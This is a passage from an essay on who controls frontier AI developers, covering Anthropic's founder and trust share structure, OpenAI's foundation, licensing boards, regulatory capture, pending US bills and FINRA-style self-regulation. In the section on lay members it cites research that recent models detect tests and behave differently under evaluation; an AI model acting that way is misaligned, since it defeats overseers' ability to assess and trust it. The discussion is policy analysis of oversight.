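| N | Mostly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

General matters include the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. Only Class A and Class N shares have financial value, so the trustees neither gain nor lose when Anthropic's share price moves.

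Each of the seven founders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, has one vote on how to use Class F, so any four can control it, according to Financial Express. This spreads power more widely than at Meta or SpaceX, where one man holds a majority of the votes. But selling more shares to the public won't weaken the founders, because Class F keeps its 50.1% however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

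The founders' majority was a late addition. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares seven drafts of the prospectus, the first draft had no founder share and left control with the trust. A later draft added Class F and a rule that if the founders can't agree, their votes divide in the same proportions as everyone else's.

Class F has no fixed end date. Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, sell too many shares or commit a serious enough fault. The founders' special votes start to disappear only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Reuters adds that the board will then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

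Class E gives employees votes because they work at Anthropic, whereas Meta's staff get votes through the ordinary shares they receive as pay. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that an employee's share of the Class E votes depends almost entirely on how much stock the employee has pledged to charity. This partly answers the objection that employee share classes give the most power to the people who would profit most from a release, since employees don't keep the money they give away. But employees with more stock can pledge more, so the richest could still have the most votes. Employees will also lose their Class E votes when the founders lose their own votes.

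### The seventh director

Most press accounts say the trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. The prospectus says only that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove them, and one seat seems to be an exception. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of an Associated Press report, the trust elects three directors by itself, and the founders and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, to appoint or remove that person. Thezvi also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

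This exception matters because the trust's three directors need a fourth vote to win. If they disagree with the founders' three, the seventh director, whom both sides must accept, decides. That requirement may produce a sensible moderate, but it also keeps the trustees from quickly forming their own board majority in an emergency.

The founders' influence over the seventh seat depends partly on a Nasdaq exemption. According to Reuters, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

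A right to appoint directors also has little effect while a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) names the directors as of October 7, shortly before the company's listing. A director appointed by the trust had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, so the trust had gone about five months without the majority it was entitled to. The board had three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

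Even with a full board, the trustees can influence particular decisions only indirectly. NDTV Profit notes that they can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, and according to the prospectus they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release that Dario Amodei favoured, they would have to persuade the directors to overrule him, or replace directors and hope the new ones did so. If the release were six weeks away, it might happen before they had finished.

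### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a yearlong search. Anthropic says that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust's chairman is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and the other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three of the lawyers who designed the trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they appoint anyone. Trustees serve one-year terms, which are meant to make them face frequent review. But the other trustees decide whether to reappoint them, and must first consult the chief executive they oversee.

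The trustees have good access to information. They can ask for anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though the company can withhold some material, such as customers' confidential data. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions. Loops gives the example of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

### How the founders could remove the trust

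Anthropic's original design allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe, since the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI developers, objected that the company had not published the size of the supermajority required. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might have been able to reach it. Even without a vote, trustees might have avoided upsetting shareholders who could remove their powers.

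By the time of the listing, this danger came mainly from the founders. Amazon and Google now hold Class N shares, which have no general vote. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights.

The unanimity requirement protects the trust, because a single founder who still believes in it can block its dissolution. But if all seven agree, the trust's survival depends on the second vote. NPR's description doesn't specify whether the founders' own 50.1% counts towards that vote. If it does, they can dissolve the trust by themselves. Thezvi writes that the founders need the employees' support to overrule the trust, which suggests that the 50.1% doesn't count.

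Roberto Tallarita, the legal scholar who criticised companies' promises to stakeholders, told NPR that if the trustees wanted to delay a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees' powers. The employees would have a lot of money at stake, since NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion. They might also have a vote, which OpenAI's staff did not need when they defeated a board with a public mission in November 2023.

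### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's structure is simpler. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director. An owner of 26% of ordinary shares could lose every board election, so the foundation's control comes from a separate right, which OpenAI confirmed the same month in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

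Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees don't have this power to veto individual releases.

But the committee has to choose to use this power. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman, or someone acting in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and that decision stands if the committee does nothing. Requiring the committee's approval for every release would be stronger, because a model could not go out while the committee delayed or remained undecided.

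Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they review the company's decisions for the foundation, they are often reviewing their own. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has kept some foundation directors off the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

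The foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI creates a further difficulty that Anthropic's trust doesn't have. The foundation has more to spend on charity when OpenAI does well, so a director could sincerely conclude that an early release would serve the public by paying for more grants. She would have no selfish motive, but the company's commercial interest would still influence her judgement of the risk.

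### How few people can replace a board

Four directors make a majority of Anthropic's board, and no single group can replace that many. The table follows the account in which the seventh director needs both the trust's nomination and the nominating committee's consent.

| Group | Directors it can replace | People who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | 3 of 7 | 3 of 5, if a simple majority decides |
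| Anthropic's founders | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Anthropic's trustees and founders together | At least 6 of 7 | 7, on the same assumption |
| OpenAI's foundation board | All | More than half of the foundation's directors |

The figure of three trustees is an assumption, because neither Anthropic's account nor the lawyers' gives the trustees' voting rule. In October, loops noted that the trust agreement was not public. If the trustees needed four votes out of five, the combined figure would be eight.

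Fewer than seven people might be able to replace a majority of Anthropic's board. Three trustees could replace the three directors the trust appoints on its own, and also the seventh director if the nominating committee consented. If that committee had three members and decided by majority, two of them would have to agree, making five people in total. If the trust appointed four directors on its own, as the simpler press accounts suggest, three trustees would be enough.

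At OpenAI, the number of people needed to replace the company's directors depends on the size of the foundation's board. On a board of nine, for example, five people could replace every director of a company whose products affect hundreds of millions of people. Because the two boards overlap, though, some of the five would probably be voting to remove themselves, so the count is a better guide to who has the legal power than to how likely they are to use it.

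Both companies spread this power among more people than Meta does, but in selectorate theory, going from one person to five or seven changes very little. It also matters who these people are, and at Anthropic, four of the seven would be founders with stakes that NPR values at more than $20 billion each. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave each with more than $4 billion.

### Acting for the public and answering to it

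Suppose a translator has lost work to Anthropic's models and believes the trustees care about catastrophes but ignore jobs. The trust's purpose includes the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, so the trustees are supposed to act for her. But she can't vote for a trustee or remove one. In the lawyers' account, the trustees must consult the company about new trustees but need not consult anyone outside it, so she lacks even the right to give her opinion, which is the weakest kind of formal voice.

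A person can act well for others without answering to them, but the lack of accountability matters when they disagree. Voters who think a mayor has misjudged their interests can replace her at the next election, even if she was right, whereas members of the public who disagree with Anthropic's trustees can only hope that the trustees change their minds.

Selectorate theory is little help in predicting how the trustees will behave, because a trustee with no shares may not care much about keeping a part-time post. The trust depends on choosing people with good motives. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

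Evidence from governments gives this gamble some support, since the women who headed Indian village councils under a quota seem to have changed spending mostly by following their own preferences. But autocracies that depended on very few people had some of the best and some of the worst economic results. A self-selecting trust could also turn out very well or very badly, and the public would have no formal way to correct it.

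### Who can sue

Anthropic's stated public purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A right to sue over that purpose could in principle make up for the lack of a vote, but only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to balance it against other interests. The translator could not sue unless she bought stock.

Delaware requires shareholders who sue a company's directors over its mission to own at least 2% of the company between them or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before Anthropic's listing, a 2% stake would cost $30 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, a charity with $2 million to invest could buy enough shares to sue. OpenAI's foundation, with its 26% stake, would pass either test.

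Winning a lawsuit would be harder, because courts defer so much to directors. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A judge can compare profits from year to year, but would struggle to decide whether releasing a model in June instead of September went against humanity's interests.

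The trustees also have legal duties, but the choice of who can enforce them is odd. According to the lawyers, Anthropic can sue to enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. So the company and its long-term investors could take the trustees to court, but people harmed by a model that the trustees failed to stop could not.

OpenAI's foundation also answers to public officials. State attorneys general in the US supervise charities on the public's behalf, and those of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. Voters elect both officials, which gives the public a distant connection to the foundation. But few Californians will choose an attorney general because of AI releases, and people in other countries have no vote.

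This connection may already have strengthened OpenAI's settlement with the attorneys general. Aprill considers the final settlement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly giving out grants, with little control over the business. She doesn't establish that the attorneys general caused the improvement, and OpenAI may have had other reasons for it. But the settlement, which OpenAI negotiated with officials it could not outvote or dismiss, gave the safety committee explicit authority to halt a release.

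### What the trust and the foundation have changed

The best evidence that these bodies matter would be a release that one of them delayed against the chief executive's wishes. Anthropic's account of the trust, the lawyers' account and Reuters' reports on the prospectus describe no such case. The trustees' visible work has been to appoint directors. They chose Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, and apparently also Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The two make up the board's safety and risk committee. Their independence is more believable than that of the risk committee members at Meta and Alphabet, who owe their seats to the founders' votes.

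Anthropic has given up potential sales by holding products back. According to the prospectus, as quoted by Reuters, the company has chosen not to build image and video generators so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. Reuters also cites the limited access programme for Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity skills. These decisions are evidence that the people who control Anthropic were cautious on those occasions, but they don't show that the trustees made them cautious. Reuters attributes both decisions to the company, and the founders might have made them even if there had been no trust.

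It is also unclear how a disagreement over a release would end. Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gave the board the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. The legal position is clearer at OpenAI, but Aprill warned that outsiders can't easily tell how well the company is governed because it doesn't have to publish much. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, but this doesn't clearly show how well the board oversees safety, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety.

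The lack of evidence of conflict could mean that the trustees are too weak to object, that they agree with the founders, or that the founders drop plans they expect the trustees to oppose. Minutes of the trustees' meetings, or a yearly list of the plans they advised against, would help to distinguish between these explanations. Publishing the trust agreement would at least show what powers the trustees have.

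### The case for insulation

The strongest argument for these structures is that the alternatives are also bad. An ordinary board can find it hard to refuse a high offer for the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh other things against the price. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% and the trust's seats also make it very hard for a bidder to win control by buying shares.

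Insulating trustees from the public may be useful too. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI's models had become much more careful about dangerous questions. She expects competition from open-source Chinese models that will probably tell users whatever they want, and she wonders whether the American companies will loosen their guardrails in response. If users elected the trustees, a candidate could win by promising fewer refusals. Trustees who choose one another don't need users' votes, so they can defend an unpopular safeguard even if the people it saves will never know they were in danger.

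But voting rules protect a company only from voters, not from financial or competitive pressure. Thezvi cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it will need a great deal of revenue regardless of what its trustees think about a particular model. A single company's trust can also do little about a race between companies. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its development of frontier models on its own, and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

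A drawback of self-selection is that people tend to choose others like themselves. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first trustees before he worked for the US government and then joined OpenAI's foundation. His experience probably makes him better at the job, but it also shows how small the pool of candidates is, since he has helped oversee two competitors at different times. Kreps described echo chambers in Silicon Valley whose leaders truly believe that their work benefits humanity, and said that someone inside one might not ask the right questions about how to measure that benefit. Thezvi complains instead that Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

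A trust could keep most of its insulation and still give outsiders a formal voice. Suppose an independent body, rather than the existing trustees, appointed two of Anthropic's five trustees. The other three could outvote them under a simple majority rule, so a hostile public could not take over the company. But the two would have the same right to request information as the others and could ask questions the others had not considered. They also would not owe their seats to the people they were supposed to check.

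## Licensing boards with public members

American states have licensing boards that decide who may work as a doctor, dentist or barber, and federal agencies approve new medicines and nuclear reactors. If frontier models needed a licence, a developer would have to satisfy a similar board before release, no matter who owned the company. Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, for example, would not let him decide whether its models were licensed.

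A public director who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade other directors, most of whom may have been chosen by the company's controllers. Under licensing, the company has to persuade the licensing board before it can release the model.

Governments already sometimes override a developer's owners. In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. This is evidence of government power over developers, but it doesn't show what effect public members have on a licensing board.

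### How a licence for a frontier model would work

Congress has not passed a federal AI law, but the bills before it contain most of the parts that a licensing system would need.

The law first has to define which models need a licence. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) used the same figure. Developers can easily work out whether a planned model will cross such a threshold, but a fixed threshold becomes less useful as they learn to get more capability from each operation.

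A changed model may need a new application. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classes such changes as "substantial modifications", which include publishing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment.

Next, the developer submits its evidence. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the government could ask for the model's code, training data, weights and architectural details. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) would give a centre at the National Security Agency access to the model at least 21 days before release. Three weeks would be too short for a board that wanted three months of testing, so a licensing law would also need to let the board pause the review period.

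The board's staff would then examine the evidence, and its members would vote. Warner's Senate bill provides possible rules, although its AI Risk Board would design tests and recommend good practice without voting on individual models. Under the bill, decisions would need a majority of members present and voting, and members would have to stay out of votes that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers.

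A board could approve the model, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as release only to vetted customers. It could also withdraw a licence if new dangers appeared. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would let a new federal department order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Companies could also lose their authorisation to operate under the bill.

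Penalties have to be large enough to deter a rich company. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine violators at least $1 million a day, and Warner's bill would fine them at least $100,000 a day after a one-week grace period. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so these minimum fines would equal about 22% and 2% of its revenue, and a developer might choose to pay the lower fine rather than comply.

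A company that is refused a license can usually ask for a hearing inside the agency and then go to court. American judges mostly ask whether the agency followed the law and had reasonable grounds, and don't decide for themselves whether the product is safe. Unless the law corrects the imbalance, someone who fears an approved model will find it harder to challenge the approval than a developer would to challenge a refusal, because federal courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury of their own.

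### Who sits on licensing boards

Members of the licensed profession effectively control most American licensing boards. Rebecca Haw Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, counted nearly 1,800 state boards that regulate occupations. The law requires about 85% of them to have a majority of members who are active in the licensed profession.

North Carolina's dental board shows how such a majority can restrict competition. Its eight members were six dentists elected by dentists, a hygienist elected by hygienists, and one consumer appointed by the governor. Dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth at lower prices. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling people without a dental licence to stop, and many did.

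The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of suppressing competition, and in 2015 the Supreme Court sided with the commission by six votes to three. The Court ruled that when people active in a market control the state board that regulates it, the board is immune from federal competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The Court recognised that professionals on a board may use public power for private advantage. A licensing board that AI developers controlled could similarly impose tests that only the largest companies could afford. However, the ruling doesn't require states to appoint more public members, and it wouldn't directly govern a federal AI board.

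The dental board's consumer member could rarely have changed a result. When all eight members voted, a motion needed five votes, so hers mattered only if exactly four of the other seven supported it. The six dentists could pass any motion they agreed on.

There is little evidence that adding a few public members makes a board stricter. *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, by Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen (2010), compared state medical boards between 1993 and 2003. Boards disciplined doctors more often if they were larger, had more staff or were independent of the rest of state government, but public oversight had no detectable effect.

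The number of disciplinary actions is a rough measure of a board's performance, since a state with better doctors should need fewer. Public members were also usually in the minority, so the study, like the German research on worker directors, can't show what a majority would do. Its finding on staff still suggests that public members without investigators may achieve less than a well-staffed board of officials.

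### Electing the regulator

Voters can have a stronger say if they choose the regulators themselves. About ten American states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity companies, while in most others the governor appoints them. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, 2003) compared residential electricity prices across states over several decades and found they were lower where voters elected the regulators.

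They explain the difference by the number of issues on each ballot. Suppose 60% of voters want tougher control of electricity prices, but only 5% care enough to change their vote for governor over it. If the electricity company's support is worth 6% of the vote, the governor gains by appointing a regulator the company likes. In a separate election for regulator, electricity is the only issue, so the 60% can get what they want.

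The same people vote in both elections, so the size of the winning coalition hardly changes. However, the elections differ in whether voters can reward or punish a leader for one particular decision. Selectorate theory in its basic form doesn't cover this difference, which is a reason to give an AI regulator a separate source of authority even when an elected president could appoint the regulator.

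Few states have changed how they select regulators, so much of the evidence compares states that may differ in other ways. Lower prices can also have a drawback. *Public Utility Regulation and Bond Ratings* (John Formby, Banamber Mishra and Paul Thistle, 1995) found that electing regulators was associated with lower credit ratings for electricity companies, which make it more expensive to borrow for new power stations. An elected AI regulator might have a similar weakness if voters enjoyed a powerful model now and its dangers appeared after the next election.

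Voters may also care more about AI than about electricity. In an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If that concern lasts, politicians who appoint a weak AI regulator may lose votes, and electing the regulator separately would add less accountability. But the question combined AI with data centres, and some of those voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills.

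### How a licensing board becomes captured

Capture happens when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often get the regulation they want because each company has a lot at stake and each member of the public has little. If a lax rule costs 100 million people $1 each and gives five companies $20 million each, the companies will hire lawyers and most of the 100 million people won't notice.

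A board that relies on developers for information is especially easy to influence. A developer knows which of its tests went badly, and it can bury a result in thousands of pages. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by giving outside assessors access to unredacted records, staff and systems. If a developer restricts that access, the assessors must describe the restriction in their report.

The prospect of a future job can also influence regulators. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Their work is similar to licensing because they decide whether to approve companies' applications. But the prospect of a job can also make regulators stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found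 that government lawyers who later joined private law firms had, if anything, enforced the rules more strictly, perhaps to prove their ability. A public member is less exposed to either incentive if no AI company would want to hire her.

Public members can lose their majority on a board when some of them miss meetings. Suppose an AI licensing board has five public members and four with ties to developers, and decides by a majority of those present. If two public members miss a meeting because they have jobs elsewhere, the members with ties to developers can outvote the rest by four to three. Paying public members properly would help, as would a rule that a vote is valid only if public members outnumber the other members present.

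An overseer can also become dependent on the developers that fund it. A board funded by licence fees from five developers would get a fifth of its income from each. Anthropic's draft bill, described later, would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. An evaluator could then be paid for a critical report, but would still want the same company to hire it again the next year. This would mostly stop being a problem if a public body chose the evaluator and charged the developer.

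Some governments have tried to change the balance between professionals and public members on the board. Since 2007, English law has required the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, to have a chair and a majority of members from outside the profession. This prevents lawyers from outvoting the other members, but it doesn't ensure that those members are well informed.

A paid consumer advocate can remedy that second problem. Florida's Office of Public Counsel employs lawyers and experts to represent customers in cases about electricity and telephone prices. Stephen Littlechild (2009) found in *Stipulated Settlements, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida* that settlements the office negotiated with companies accounted for most of the value of price reductions there over about 25 years. Regulators might have ordered some of those reductions anyway,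 and the companies won concessions in return.

An advocate at an AI licensing board could see the developer's evidence, commission her own tests and question the company's experts. She could also have the right to appeal against an approval, which would fill the gap left by the rules on who can sue. Every member of the board would hear her arguments, so she might do more for the public than one extra public member would.

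### Whether lay members can judge frontier models

One objection to public members is that they don't understand the technology. A retired teacher, for example, can't read a model's weights or tell a well-designed test from a poor one. If she always follows the experts' advice, her vote adds nothing, and if she ignores it, she may approve something dangerous or block something useful.

Specialists have a similar problem. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that this assumption is weakening because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. If so, even full access to a model may not reveal what it will do after release. Replacing the teacher with a computer scientist would help with many questions but wouldn't solve the problem of models behaving differently under test.

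One researcher, Rost, judges the accountability of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to be strong in its regulation of AI medical devices. The FDA reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 such devices. But most were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI, which frontier developers build.

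Advocates of public members reply that experts can estimate how likely a model is to cause harm but have no special authority on how much risk other people should bear. Suppose one model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and another is nearly certain to kill 100 through bad medical advice. The expected number of deaths is about 100 in both cases, but the board still has to decide whether to treat the two models alike and what benefits would justify licensing either one.

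The FRONTIER Act contains this kind of decision. It defines an acceptable level of protection as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This resembles the earlier comparison of total benefit with total harm. But the definition gives no method for weighing a new cancer treatment against a small chance of a deadly cyberattack. The only harms it counts are disasters that each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so it excludes losses such as a translator's income.

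Expert facts and public values can't be fully separated. Whoever chooses the tests decides which dangers the board hears about, and a "99.9% chance of no disaster" sounds safer than a one in 1,000 chance of one. Lay members therefore need their own advisers and enough time to question the company's. With that support, they seem well suited to deciding what risk is acceptable, but not whether a particular test is sound. A board could let a technical panel reject a model for inadequate evidence, and require the consent of a majority of its public members to approve one that passed.

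### The proposals in late 2026

Only one of the main American proposals, Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would create something close to a full licence. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, and pause other advanced development until a new agency has a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need authorisation to develop the most advanced models and approval to release them.

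| Proposal | Main backers | Power to stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Yes, by refusing approval | A new federal department |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | If the developer doesn't take part in testing | Department of Energy |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Warner | If the developer doesn't give early access | Attorney General, through the courts |
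| FRONTIER Act | Representative Jay Obernolte and 11 co-sponsors from both parties | In an emergency | Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu | In certain emergencies | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | If a disaster is imminent | A federal judge |
| OpenAI's blueprint | OpenAI | No | The developer |

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as reproduced by congress.wiki, nobody could release a covered model without taking part in the government's testing programme and handing over information. This resembles licensing, but a developer that did both could still release a model that got a bad result, unless Congress later added a power to refuse.

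The FRONTIER Act would license the outside organisations that assess developers. Each would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if that changed or if models it had verified proved too dangerous. It would report on the largest developers at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes an emergency power in Lieu's bill to order a company to shut a model down.

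Emergency powers leave the burden of proof with the government. Under a licensing system, a model stays unreleased if the board is unsure, while under these bills it stays available unless an official finds it dangerous enough to act. Anthropic's draft makes intervention harder still. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge protects a company from a vindictive administration, a reasonable concern for a developer that had to suspend its models in June, but it also adds a step when danger is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, The Straits Times reports.

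OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that representative government should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. It supports a compulsory federal evaluation before the most capable models go on sale. But the evaluators could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If the government missed its deadline, even for lack of staff, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so in the earlier ordering of formal voice, the government's role counts as giving advice that the company must answer.

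None of these proposals appears to reserve a deciding vote for members of the public. Sanders and Casar's proposal includes an advisory board of AI experts. The FRONTIER Act relies on officials and expert panels, although it would let state attorneys general, most of whom are elected, receive the assessors' reports and sue developers that broke the rules.

Warner's Senate bill describes its board in the most detail. Five federal officials would each select at least one member, and the Secretary of Commerce would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers. The ban on members voting when their employer would benefit is hard to apply to developers' employees. A strict reading would exclude them from most decisions about testing standards, since a laxer standard would save their employers money, while a loose reading would let the industry help write its own tests. Members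 would also need a security clearance and lose their seats if the government refused one, so public members could serve only with its approval.

Congress is unlikely to settle any of this quickly. In September, Senate negotiators had a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed enforceable standards and continuous independent testing (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*). But in December there was still no clear agreement on the core of a bill (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

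Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still be short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto from President Trump, who has opposed measures that might hold the industry back. The current bills also lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Warner could add public members to his board with a few lines of text, but they would have no say over releases unless he also gave the board the power to refuse them.

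## Standards bodies and who sits on them

With licensing bills stalled in Congress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body run or funded by an industry that writes and enforces rules for its own members. It is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA gets most of its power from federal law, but the AI body would not have that legal backing.

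### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes those that break the rules. They fund it through fees. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member.

FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. Expulsion is more severe because a firm that loses its membership generally can't stay in business.

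The threat of expulsion also makes smaller penalties enforceable. Suppose a brokerage firm earns $50 million a year and FINRA fines it $10 million. The firm pays, because it could lose its whole business if it refused. If membership were optional and worth only $2 million to the firm, it would resign instead. A voluntary body could ask members to sign a contract to pay fines even after they leave, but a company that expected large fines probably wouldn't sign.

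The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can change the rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits the power Congress can give a private body. A private AI body that could ban models from the American market would probably face the same objection.

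FINRA's by-laws require more public governors than industry governors. Of the usual 22 seats, public governors hold 11, industry governors hold ten and the chief executive holds one. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, medium-sized firms one and large firms three. The board appoints the other three and all the public governors. Investors have no vote, so the public governors, like Anthropic's trustees, are not accountable to the public they act for.

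### FINRA's record

FINRA's public seats date partly from a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which was supposed to police its own members. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded stocks. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of the stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

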